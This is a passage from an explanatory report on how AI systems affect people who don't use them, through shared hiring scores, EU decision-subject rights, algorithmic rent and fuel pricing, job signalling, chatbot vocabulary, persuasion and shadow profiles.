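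The argument is weaker when deployers accept everyone who clears a threshold. An extra phone contract costs a phone company little, and nobody else gets a contract because CK was refused one. Suppose a million people apply to three phone companies, each of which refuses the lowest-scoring 10 per cent. About 1,000 people will be refused by all three if the companies' scores are independent, but 100,000 will be if the companies buy the same score. Hedden and Raghavan accept that fixed thresholds have this effect, but object that assuming fixed thresholds in hiring amounts to assuming that separate algorithms create more jobs. That objection is fair for jobs, but it doesn't apply to phone contracts and probably doesn't apply to many kinds of insurance or public benefits.

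Loans fall in between. Hedden and Raghavan argue that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend and that borrowers can take on only so much debt. This may be true of a bank in a given month, but over a longer period, a bank that sees too few good scores could lend less and put the money elsewhere. A shared score would then affect how many people get credit as well as which people get it.

Sharing an algorithm may also make hiring worse for employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person, using either their own evaluators or a more accurate shared algorithm. They proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own evaluators. When both firms use the same ranking, one error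 in it can lead both to make a worse hire, whereas a separate evaluator provides an independent judgment. Hedden and Raghavan describe the loss in this model as modest.

Hedden and Raghavan are more troubled that a shared system's mistakes may never be discovered. An employer learns how good someone is by hiring her. If the only algorithm in use underrates her, no employer hires her and the error persists. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms led to better hires overall than a single one of similar quality. A single algorithm that pooled all their information did better still, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build one in practice, because firms would have to collect and combine the information held by every separate evaluator.

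### What EU law gives a decision subject

Two EU laws give rights to the people these decisions affect. The older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

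The three exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, and when she has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15 separately entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

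SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court handling OQ's case saw that, if so, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the CJEU ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

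Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a person doesn't have to invoke it. This is important for people who don't know that a vendor exists. But OQ did not win outright. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to settle whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception covered SCHUFA's scoring, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions of that exception.

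Much now depends on what "draws strongly" means in practice. By similar reasoning, a hiring vendor could be making decisions if employers reject nearly everyone it doesn't recommend. The vendor would have a better case that it isn't if recruiters read those applications and often interviewed the applicants. The employer's records could settle this. If an employer interviews 1 in 500 applicants with low scores and half of those with high scores, its claim that staff decide for themselves would be hard to believe.

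The Austrian phone case led to a second CJEU judgment, in February 2025, on how much a vendor must explain. The court held that CK could demand an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in terms she could understand. A vendor that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the vendor's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. SCHUFA's refusal to give OQ any detail about its factors would be harder to defend under this rule.

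The newer right is in Article 86 of the AI Act. A person may ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a recruiter's involvement would not rule it out. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

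The timing of the EU AI Act's duties for listed high-risk systems is unsettled. Most were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that delayed them came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. That regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the new deadlines in 2027 and 2028. Tech Jacks Solutions, describing the provisional text, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for listed uses such as employment.

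Whether people can already rely on Article 86 is open to argument, because it is in a different chapter from the duties on vendors and deployers but covers only high-risk systems. The GDPR rights are unaffected.

The list of high-risk uses also leaves out private lettings as such, though it includes hiring, credit scoring, and pricing for life and health insurance. The nurse in the imagined city could rely on Article 22 if nobody at the agency looked at her file. She could rely on Article 86 only if the ranking assessed her creditworthiness or fell under another listed use.

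Both laws deal with one decision at a time. An applicant rejected by ten employers could ask each one for an explanation and still not learn whether the employers' systems tend to fail the same people. Bommasani and colleagues could measure this pattern only because pymetrics gave them its records, and they recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. The family queueing at viewings has no claim under either article, because no agency made a decision about them.

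## Effects that travel through prices and jobs

The family queueing at viewings may also pay more rent because of software that its own landlord doesn't use. When some sellers charge more, their rivals can usually charge a little more too without losing customers. Competition lawyers call this umbrella pricing. *Greater scope for cartel damages recovery following the Court of Justice's ruling* (Boyle, Bolster and Bronfentrinker, 2014) describes it as companies outside a cartel charging more than a competitive market would allow, because the cartel has pushed up the general price level. Anything else that raises one seller's price, including pricing software, can have the same effect.

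### How a landlord without the software comes to charge more

Suppose two landlords, A and B, own similar flats in one district. A landlord who charges p euros a day while the other charges q lets 100 − 2p + q flats, and each of those flats costs €10 a day to run. The landlord's daily profit is:

(p − 10) × (100 − 2p + q)

This is highest when p = 30 + q/4. If both landlords follow that rule, each charges €40 and lets 60 flats.

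Landlord A starts using software that raises its rent to €50. B's best reply is to charge 30 + 50/4, or €42.50. B's tenants pay €2.50 a day more, about €75 a month, although they have no link to the software and B may not even know that A uses it. B lets 65 flats, five more than before, because some of A's tenants have moved there. B's tenants pay about 28 per cent of all the extra rent paid in the district.

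This lowers landlord A's daily profit from €1,800 to €1,700 and raises landlord B's to €2,112.50. If the software set both rents at €50, each landlord would earn €2,000. Higher rents are therefore much easier to sustain when competing landlords share the software than when only one uses it.

Tenants of both landlords are bystanders, because the software prices the flat and makes no decision about the person who lives in it.

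### Rental software in the United States

The best-studied real case is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to the managers of large apartment buildings. It owned YieldStar and in December 2017 bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO). *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reports that over 95 per cent of landlords using such software were then RealPage customers. The landlords were numerous and mostly small relative to their markets. In the ten metropolitan areas that Calder-Wang and Kim studied most closely, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, was below 80 for building ownership but approached 3,000 for software adoption in Seattle.

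The study used annual rents and occupancy for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Evidence of who used the software and when came from archived industry surveys, press releases and management companies' social media. By 2019, users of the software managed about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the flats.

Higher rents in those buildings would not prove that the software weakened competition. It might simply notice changes in demand sooner than a manager would. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore worked out what each explanation predicts:

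| | If the software responds faster to demand | If it sets rents to maximise users' joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Users compared with non-users in a recession | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Users compared with non-users in a boom | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Users in areas where more rivals share the software | Rents and occupancy move together | Rents rise and occupancy falls |

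Rents during the recession supported the explanation based on faster responses. In 2009, users charged 3.8 per cent less than non-users with buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. From 2015 to 2018, they charged 2 to 2.7 per cent more, and their buildings were emptier.

This is good evidence for the defence landlords usually offer. AAMD's *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, published by a Denver landlords' association, points out that a day's rent on an empty flat can't be recovered, so the software recommends cuts when flats stay vacant. Those cuts can also help tenants elsewhere. If A's rent in the invented district fell to €30, B would do best to charge €37.50. An account of umbrella pricing that counted only the increases would be one-sided.

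Faster responses cannot explain everything. Within a metropolitan area, users charged more and had more empty flats in neighbourhoods where a larger share of flats used the same product. For each additional ten percentage points in that share, rents were about 0.4 per cent higher for YieldStar users and 0.7 per cent higher for LRO users. If a neighbourhood were simply becoming more popular, it should have had fuller buildings as well as higher rents. The share of flats using the other product made no clear difference to rents.

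Costs could still have differed between neighbourhoods in ways the data didn't show. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore built a model of how renters choose between flats in ten metropolitan areas. In the model, a building that alone raises its rent by 1 per cent loses about 3 per cent of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data do so together, they lose only about 1.3 per cent, so landlords who price as a group can charge more. Calder-Wang and Kim then calculated the running costs that the observed rents would imply under competition and under joint pricing, and tested which set was more plausible. Before the 2017 takeover, joint pricing fitted better among users of the same product. The researchers found no significant evidence of joint pricing between YieldStar and LRO users.

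The paper estimates that joint pricing added about $25 a month to the rent of each flat in 2019, or 1.4 per cent of the average rent in its sample. Across the 4.2 million American flats priced with the software, this comes to $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion.

None of this includes umbrella pricing. The estimate covers only users' own flats and holds other landlords' behaviour fixed. Calder-Wang and Kim expect that a full calculation would give a larger total because other landlords would raise their rents too. Umbrella pricing also affects comparisons between users and non-users. In the invented district, A's rent rose by €10, but it was only €7.50 above B's afterwards, so anyone who treated B as unaffected would underestimate what the software did. (Experiments designed to isolate such spillovers come later.)

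Other landlords may raise rents by less than the best reply in the example, because real landlords can be slow to react. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without the software set markups 49 per cent above the profitable level in 2009–2011 and 29 per cent below it in 2016–2019. Landlords who miss a boom in their own city might also be slow to notice that rents next door have risen.

### Disputes over the size of the effect

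The US government's estimate was much larger. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also tried to separate the effect of coordination from any gains in efficiency. It put the cost at $70 a month for each affected flat and over $3.8 billion in total in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Part of the difference may come from assumptions about how many landlords coordinate. Calder-Wang and Kim's figure rises from $25 to $53 if all RealPage customers price together, rather than YieldStar and LRO users coordinating in separate groups.

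The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) acknowledges that the government estimate's measure of how renters respond to prices doesn't vary with how readily landlords outside the group supply more flats. This weakness matters for umbrella pricing because tenants can escape a rent rise by moving only if those landlords have enough empty flats.

Critics doubt that the software could control rents. The opinion article *Why Algorithmic Pricing Rather Benefits Consumers* (RealClearMarkets, 2024) argues that landlords use it for no more than 35 per cent of rented multifamily properties in any market, leaving tenants plenty of alternatives. That figure depends on how broadly the market is defined. Calder-Wang and Kim divided each of their 50 metropolitan areas into four rent levels, and in 29 of the resulting 200 groups, more than half of the buildings used such software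 in 2019. Their data covers mainly large, professionally managed buildings, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But a tenant looking for that kind of building may have fewer alternatives than a citywide average suggests.

An article published by PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, gives a better reason to expect a small effect. A nearly full building cannot take many tenants from a neighbour that raises its rent, so the neighbour already faces little competition from it and gains little by coordinating with it. This could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is only $25. The full building's future tenants may still face higher rents, because a landlord with more applicants than flats has a reason to charge more.

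It also remains unclear why the rents look coordinated, because Calder-Wang and Kim never saw the software's code. The operator might have programmed it to set rents jointly, but the software might also have underestimated how many tenants would leave after a rent rise, or ignored how rivals would respond. Tenants could pay the same in each case, but only in the first would the operator have decided to coordinate rents. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) examines whether pooling landlords' data could have raised rents without collusion.

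### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations are a useful comparison because their prices change several times a day and the law makes those prices public. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened after AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Two of the researchers explain the method in a shorter article, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

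No list of users existed, so the team looked for sudden changes in four measures of how each station set prices: how often it changed them, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these measures had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them with changes in the summer of 2017.

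A station that expected higher profits for some other reason might also have been more likely to buy the software. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether a particular station would, since head offices may subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to conditions at one station. Using these predictions, they estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between the price and the station's costs, by about 15 per cent. On a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add 1.2 cents to the pump price.

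Margins rose much more at stations with local competitors than at stations without any, as expected if the software weakened competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher when all had adopted the software than when none had. Stations in markets where all had adopted it also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. If a rival matches every cut at once, cutting prices attracts hardly any customers and soon stops being worthwhile.

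The markets most relevant to umbrella pricing are those where only one of two stations adopted pricing software. In the 2020 working-paper version, Assad, Clark and colleagues found no change in market-level margins there, compared with a 28 per cent increase where both adopted. Drivers who filled up at the other station therefore don't seem to have paid more. This fits the invented district, where raising the rent alone cost landlord A money. Umbrella pricing requires a seller to keep its price high, and a station with one nearby competitor may be unable to. A larger group of users might be able to, but this study cannot show whether their remaining rivals would raise prices too.

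The researchers also couldn't see which software each station used. The increase might come from rivals sharing one supplier, or from different products that each learned to match price cuts. Only the first would be an effect of a dominant system. The rent study is more informative on this point because it identifies the product.

### Who can claim compensation

American renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, alleging that RealPage's rent-pricing software let landlords collude. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage separately in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in the renters' case on 15 October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Under the settlements, 41 landlords and management companies will pay a total of $359.9 million (IBTimes UK, *Paid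 Rent Between 2018 and 2025*). They deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations.

The dismissal covers only the companies that settled, despite Strupp's headline. Claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue, according to IBTimes UK. Public authorities have also been settling with individual landlords. In September, the District of Columbia settled with two more for $9.3 million (Monterose, 2026, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

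After lawyers' fees and litigation expenses, about $222 million of the fund will be left for renters, minus administration costs. Each renter's payment will depend on the rent they paid and the estimated overcharge in their local market, which ranges from 2 to 13 per cent. These percentages are a way of dividing the money, since the court made no finding that anyone was overcharged.

According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, a renter must have lived in a property licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025 to qualify. Under such a rule, A's tenants in the invented district could claim, but B's would get nothing.

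European law is more open to claims from people in the position of B's tenants. In 2008 the Austrian authorities fined several lift manufacturers, including Kone, Otis and Schindler, for operating a cartel. ÖBB-Infrastruktur, a subsidiary of the Austrian railways, had bought its lifts and escalators from companies outside the cartel. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, it still claimed about €1.84 million from cartel members, arguing that its own suppliers had charged more because the cartel existed.

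In June 2014 that court ruled that cartel members can be liable for such losses even when the buyer had no contract with them. The buyer must prove that the other suppliers raised their prices in response to the cartel's, as Greenberg Traurig's *EU's Highest Court Rules Cartel Victims Can Claim Damages* explains. The court was answering a question of law from Austria's supreme court and did not decide whether ÖBB had suffered such a loss.

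B's tenants would have trouble using the ruling. They would need evidence of why B raised its rent, and B could attribute the increase to rising wages or a new tram stop. They would also need to show that a cartel existed. Clark and Ershov note that software can produce high prices without competitors communicating, and that a company's independent decision to adopt such software would not break competition law in most countries. The tenants might then have no one to sue, even if they paid as much as they would under a cartel.

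### When the AI supplier charges more

Landlords may also raise rents because the software they use has become expensive. Suppose A's supplier charges €4 a day for each flat A lets, which raises A's running costs from €10 to €14 per flat. If the two landlords compete rather than collude, A's rent settles at about €42.13 a day and B's at €40.53. A's tenants pay a little over half of the fee. B's tenants pay 53 cents a day more, although B buys nothing from the supplier.

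How much of a fee companies pass on to customers depends on how customers respond to prices. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, companies sell competing varieties of a product and set prices by adding a fixed percentage to their costs. With a markup of 25 per cent, a fee of €4 per unit raises the price by €5.

The model also includes an access fee, which a company pays once to use the AI. This fee doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, but it drives some companies out of the market. Suppose the markup is again 25 per cent and customers spend €100 million a year in total. A company then needs sales of five times its fixed costs to break even. With fixed costs of €1 million, the market has room for 20 companies. An access fee of €1 million doubles those costs and halves the number of companies to 10. Customers then have less to choose from, even if no price has gone up. A regulator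 who caps only one of the two fees may achieve little, because the supplier can raise the other.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI look for work in other parts of the economy, where the added competition may lower wages, including those of people who never used AI and whose own jobs it didn't replace. Expensive AI would normally limit this by giving companies a reason to keep their staff. But a supplier with market power can set its fees just low enough that companies still save money by replacing workers. The fees then take up savings that might otherwise have made products cheaper.

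Athey and Scott Morton's paper presents a theoretical model and contains no data on actual AI fees. It also assumes that a single foreign supplier takes the fees out of the country. If the country taxed the supplier's profits and spent the money at home, the overall loss would be smaller.

### Job applications that carry less information

AI can also harm job applicants by making it harder for employers to tell them apart. A carefully tailored cover letter used to take time, so employers could learn something about the applicant from it. Economists call this a signal, and it works only if the people employers want can produce it more easily than others can.

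Suppose 50 strong and 50 weak applicants compete for 50 interviews, and each thinks an interview is worth three hours of effort. A good cover letter takes a strong applicant one hour to write and a weak one four, so only the strong applicants write one, and the employer interviews all of them. A chatbot then cuts the time to a few minutes for anyone who uses it. Now everybody sends a good letter, the employer has to choose at random, and a strong applicant's chance of an interview falls from 100 to 50 per cent. The same is true for a strong applicant who still spends an hour writing her own letter, because the employer can't tell that she did.

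In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They measured how closely each application was tailored to the job advertised. Before chatbots became common, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they were not. The researchers then used a model of the market to simulate hiring if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

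Those percentages come from a simulation in which letters are worthless, so they are probably closer to an upper limit than to what has happened in most jobs. Employers can also use references, tests or work samples. But these favour people who already have a record, and a shift towards automated tests would give vendors such as pymetrics more influence.

This loss, like the surge of rental applications in the imagined city, comes from the general spread of AI and not from any one chatbot.

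### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employers may also hire fewer beginners because AI can do some of the work beginners used to do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they do not present this as a general collapse in employment.

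The 19 per cent gap is relative, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment in the comparison group rose from 100 to 111, the gap would be about 19 per cent. Slower hiring could produce it without any dismissals. The people affected would then be graduates who never got an offer and who may not know that AI played a part.

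Remote work, rather than AI, could explain why young people have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI. Many of the most exposed jobs, such as programming, are also easy to do from home. Beginners who rarely meet experienced colleagues are harder to train, and an employer whose staff all work remotely may prefer to hire somebody experienced or somebody cheaper abroad.

Comparing exposed jobs that people can do from home with exposed jobs that they can't would help separate the explanations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the same researchers' original 2025 study, reported that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. This makes remote work less plausible as the only cause, but it could still explain part of the gap. Data on which employers had adopted AI would be stronger evidence than a score for how exposed each occupation is. A gap measured by occupation also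 cannot be attributed to any one AI system, because employers of people in the same occupation use different systems.

### Electricity bills

Households can also pay for AI through their electricity bills, because data centres use a lot of power and may require new lines and power stations. Suppose a network costs €900 million a year and delivers 9 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. New data centres use another billion kilowatt-hours and require upgrades costing €200 million a year. If all customers pay the same rate, the price rises to 11 cents, and a household using 3,000 kilowatt-hours pays €30 more a year. If the upgrades cost only €50 million a year, the price falls to 9.5 cents, because the data centres help pay for the existing network. The result depends heavily on local spare capacity and on how regulators divide the bill.

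The AI industry as a whole causes this effect, along with the other businesses that use data centres. A single data centre may run several companies' models, and if the leading system closed, its rivals would probably take over much of its work and its demand for power.

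## Effects that travel through language, beliefs and personal data

People who never use a chatbot may still pick up words and opinions from talking to friends who do. Those friends may also give the chatbot information about them.

### Words that chatbots favour

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", far more often than people did, and these words soon became more common in academic writing. That doesn't show that anyone's vocabulary changed, because authors can paste in a chatbot's sentences. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" had also become more common in talks at machine learning conferences, but chatbots may have helped to write those scripts too.

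Unscripted conversation is better evidence, because speakers have to find their own words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched podcasts for the change in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). They have since extended the study to 824,634 English-language episodes (737,083 hours) published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept only episodes with real exchanges between speakers, and used software trained on human ratings to remove those that sounded scripted.

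To find out which words ChatGPT favours, researchers had OpenAI's models edit thousands of texts, nearly all written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and compared the vocabulary before and after editing. They then estimated how often people would have said each word if ChatGPT had never come out, using a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that the models neither favour nor avoid and whose use had followed a similar trend before the release.

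The share of episodes containing "delve" rose above this estimate and later fell below it:

| Type of podcast | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | By the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Broad sample of podcasts | +9% | −35% |

The fall began around the time OpenAI released a newer model for free and "delve" became widely known as a sign of AI writing. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so.

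Some of these words were already becoming more common before 2022, so Yakura and colleagues checked whether the rise after ChatGPT's release merely continued an earlier trend. They repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates and found no similar rise, which makes a coincidence much less likely.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After a three-minute break, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

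The experiment is strong evidence that people pick up words directly from a chatbot. It can't show how podcast speakers came to use those words, since nobody knows which speakers used ChatGPT. A host might have talked to ChatGPT, read text it had written, or copied a guest. Suppose a quarter of podcasts had speakers who used ChatGPT, and "delve" became 2.76 times as common in those podcasts but did not change in the rest. The overall rise would be 44 per cent, the same as if every podcast had used the word 44 per cent more.

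In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) explain that separating these possibilities would require following individual speakers for years and recording how much AI text they saw and how often they used AI themselves. Their study of 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts found a moderate overall rise in words associated with AI and no clear change in synonyms. "Delve" went from roughly 30 uses to roughly 50, too few to rule out chance.

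The words could plausibly spread to non-users too. Levin Brinkmann, one of Yakura's co-authors, said in Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* that people unconsciously imitate those around them. But the team has only simulated this spread. In the simulation, a word favoured by one well-connected source reached people who had no contact with that source.

Picking up the word "meticulous" does little harm, but the later decline of "delve" is more of a problem for non-users. Its use fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, so some speakers have probably given up a word they would otherwise have used. Yakura and colleagues warn that listeners may come to associate such words with low skill or careless use of AI. A non-user who has always said "delve" could then be judged the same way.

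### Less variety in writing

AI also seems to make people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several studies of this. In one, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar. Another, of 880,000 texts, found that AI left the core content unchanged but made the style simpler and more uniform. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) adds evidence from randomised trials that AI assistance can change the views people express in their writing.

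These studies compare users with other writers, or texts before and after AI editing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examined whether academic English still contains traces of the author's first language. The traces had weakened since chatbots appeared, and they weakened further when a model rewrote abstracts. Few authors have a model rewrite everything, so the second drop is an upper limit on the effect in practice. The researchers suggest that familiarity with AI text may gradually change how people write even when they don't use AI, but they did not test this.

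Non-users may lose something even if their own writing stays the same, because they have less variety to read. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe this with a mathematical model. Each writer's style settles at:

a = (1 − λ)r + λq

Here r is the style the writer prefers, q is the chatbot's style, and λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. For example, one writer might naturally begin 80 per cent of her paragraphs with the main point and another 20 per cent, while the chatbot does so 50 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.5, the two writers settle at 65 and 35 per cent, which halves the difference between them.

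Writers gain from conforming when editors and employers reward a standard style. They have less reason to consider how much readers benefit from their distinctiveness, so they may conform more than is best for everyone. But Thejaswi and colleagues acknowledge that shared conventions also make text clearer, which could help a non-user reading in a second language. The study relies on theory and simulations, so it can't establish whether readers have lost more than they gained.

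### Opinions passed from person to person

A chatbot that persuades one person might also change the mind of a friend who never talks to it. Social scientists call this a two-step flow, in which some people receive a message directly and pass it on to others in their own words. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) traces the idea to work by Katz and Lazarsfeld in 1955.

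There is good evidence for the first step, that AI can change the views of people who talk to it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points further and AI moved them about 13 points further. In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

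Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not measure whether participants went on to influence other people, because the researchers questioned only the participants. Suppose each participant talks to four friends who don't use AI, and each friend's opinion moves a tenth as much as the participant's. Each friend would move by 1.3 points, for a total of 5.2 points, which would add 40 per cent to the direct effect. The results are compatible with this outcome, but also with one in which the friends ignore the participant and the addition is zero.

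A participant who repeats the AI's argument to a friend would probably be less persuasive than the AI. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The participant would face similar limits and would probably have forgotten much of the argument.

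However, the persuaders in these experiments were strangers, and people may listen more to someone they trust. A friend might also pass on false claims in good faith. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones.

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* also cites research suggesting that people often adopt a contested opinion only after hearing it repeatedly. A non-user might therefore change her mind if five of her friends have been persuaded, but not if only one has. She might also keep quiet about her disagreement if she thinks she is in the minority.

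One experiment measured how something learned from a machine passes between people, although it was a game strategy and not an opinion. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people play a game of moving through a network and collecting points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach much larger rewards later, which people rarely discovered for themselves.

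The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the best strategy through practice. In later generations, each person chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, so from the third generation on, people learned only from other people. The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of the 15 groups that started with machines. In the 15 groups without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered it. The groups that started with machines scored about 405 points more than the others in the second generation and 229 points more in the last, so just over half of the advantage remained among people several steps removed from a machine.

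The experiment shows that people can pass on what they learned from a machine, but opinions may not spread as well. Players saw one another's scores before choosing whom to copy, and most who could choose a machine did so. In a computer simulation of the experiment, the machines' contribution did not last when learners copied someone at random. Listeners have no such score to help them decide whether to adopt an opinion about immigration.

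Persuasion can also affect non-users without anyone passing on a belief. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The children the charity helps could benefit from the extra money even if the donors never mentioned the conversation. About four and a half months later, neither the fundraisers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

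### What friends reveal

A company can also learn about people who have no account with it. Users of a social network often upload their address books, which include people who have never joined. If the same person appears in many address books, the company can infer things about her from what it knows about the users who uploaded them. Researchers call the result a shadow profile.

This works because friends tend to be alike. Suppose 20 per cent of people in a town have a certain trait. Among the friends of people with the trait, 40 per cent also have it, compared with 15 per cent among the friends of people without it. A non-user appears in five users' address books, and three of those users have the trait. If each friend counts as independent evidence, the chance that she has it rises from 20 to about 70 per cent. The company could then guess that she has the trait, although she has told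 it nothing, and it would be wrong in about 30 per cent of such cases. If none of the five had the trait, the chance that she has it would fall to about 4 per cent.

Researchers usually have no data on non-users, so they can't check whether such guesses about them are right. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) avoided this problem by treating some members of a social network as if they had never joined. The researchers hid everything these people had said about themselves and tried to predict their sexual orientation from the contact lists of the remaining members. They varied the size of the network and the share of members who uploaded their lists. However, people who avoid social networks may differ from people who join them, so the method could be less accurate for real non-users. Gayo-Avello had earlier studied people with accounts in *All liaisons are dangerous when all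 your friends are known to us* (2010) and found that publishing their contacts was enough to put sensitive information at risk.

A larger company can be much more likely to receive a non-user's details from several of their friends. If a non-user has 20 friends and each has a 10 per cent chance of sharing their contacts with the company, the chance that at least three do so is about 32 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent chance, it is about 96 per cent.

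These studies concern social networks and predate modern chatbots. Chatbot users may reveal more about other people than a contact list does, since they can paste in whole conversations. *IDP-Bench* (2026) mentions a journalist who gave a chatbot other people's WhatsApp messages while drafting an article. The benchmark tests whether language models protect information that concerns several people, but it doesn't measure how accurately a model could infer a non-user's traits from her friends' chats.

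The risk also depends on the operator's choices. A model may reveal a secret about a user's friend in an answer, but a company can build a profile of that friend only if it keeps the conversations and connects the ones that mention her. The profile could then affect her credit or tenant score.

When sharing one person's data harms someone else, economists call the harm a data externality. Suppose a company would pay up to €5 for Ana's messages, and Ana would accept €2. The messages reveal something that her friend Ben would pay €4 to keep private. If Ana sells them for €3, she gains €1 and the company gains €2. The sale doesn't need Ben's permission, yet he loses €4, which is more than the other two gain together.

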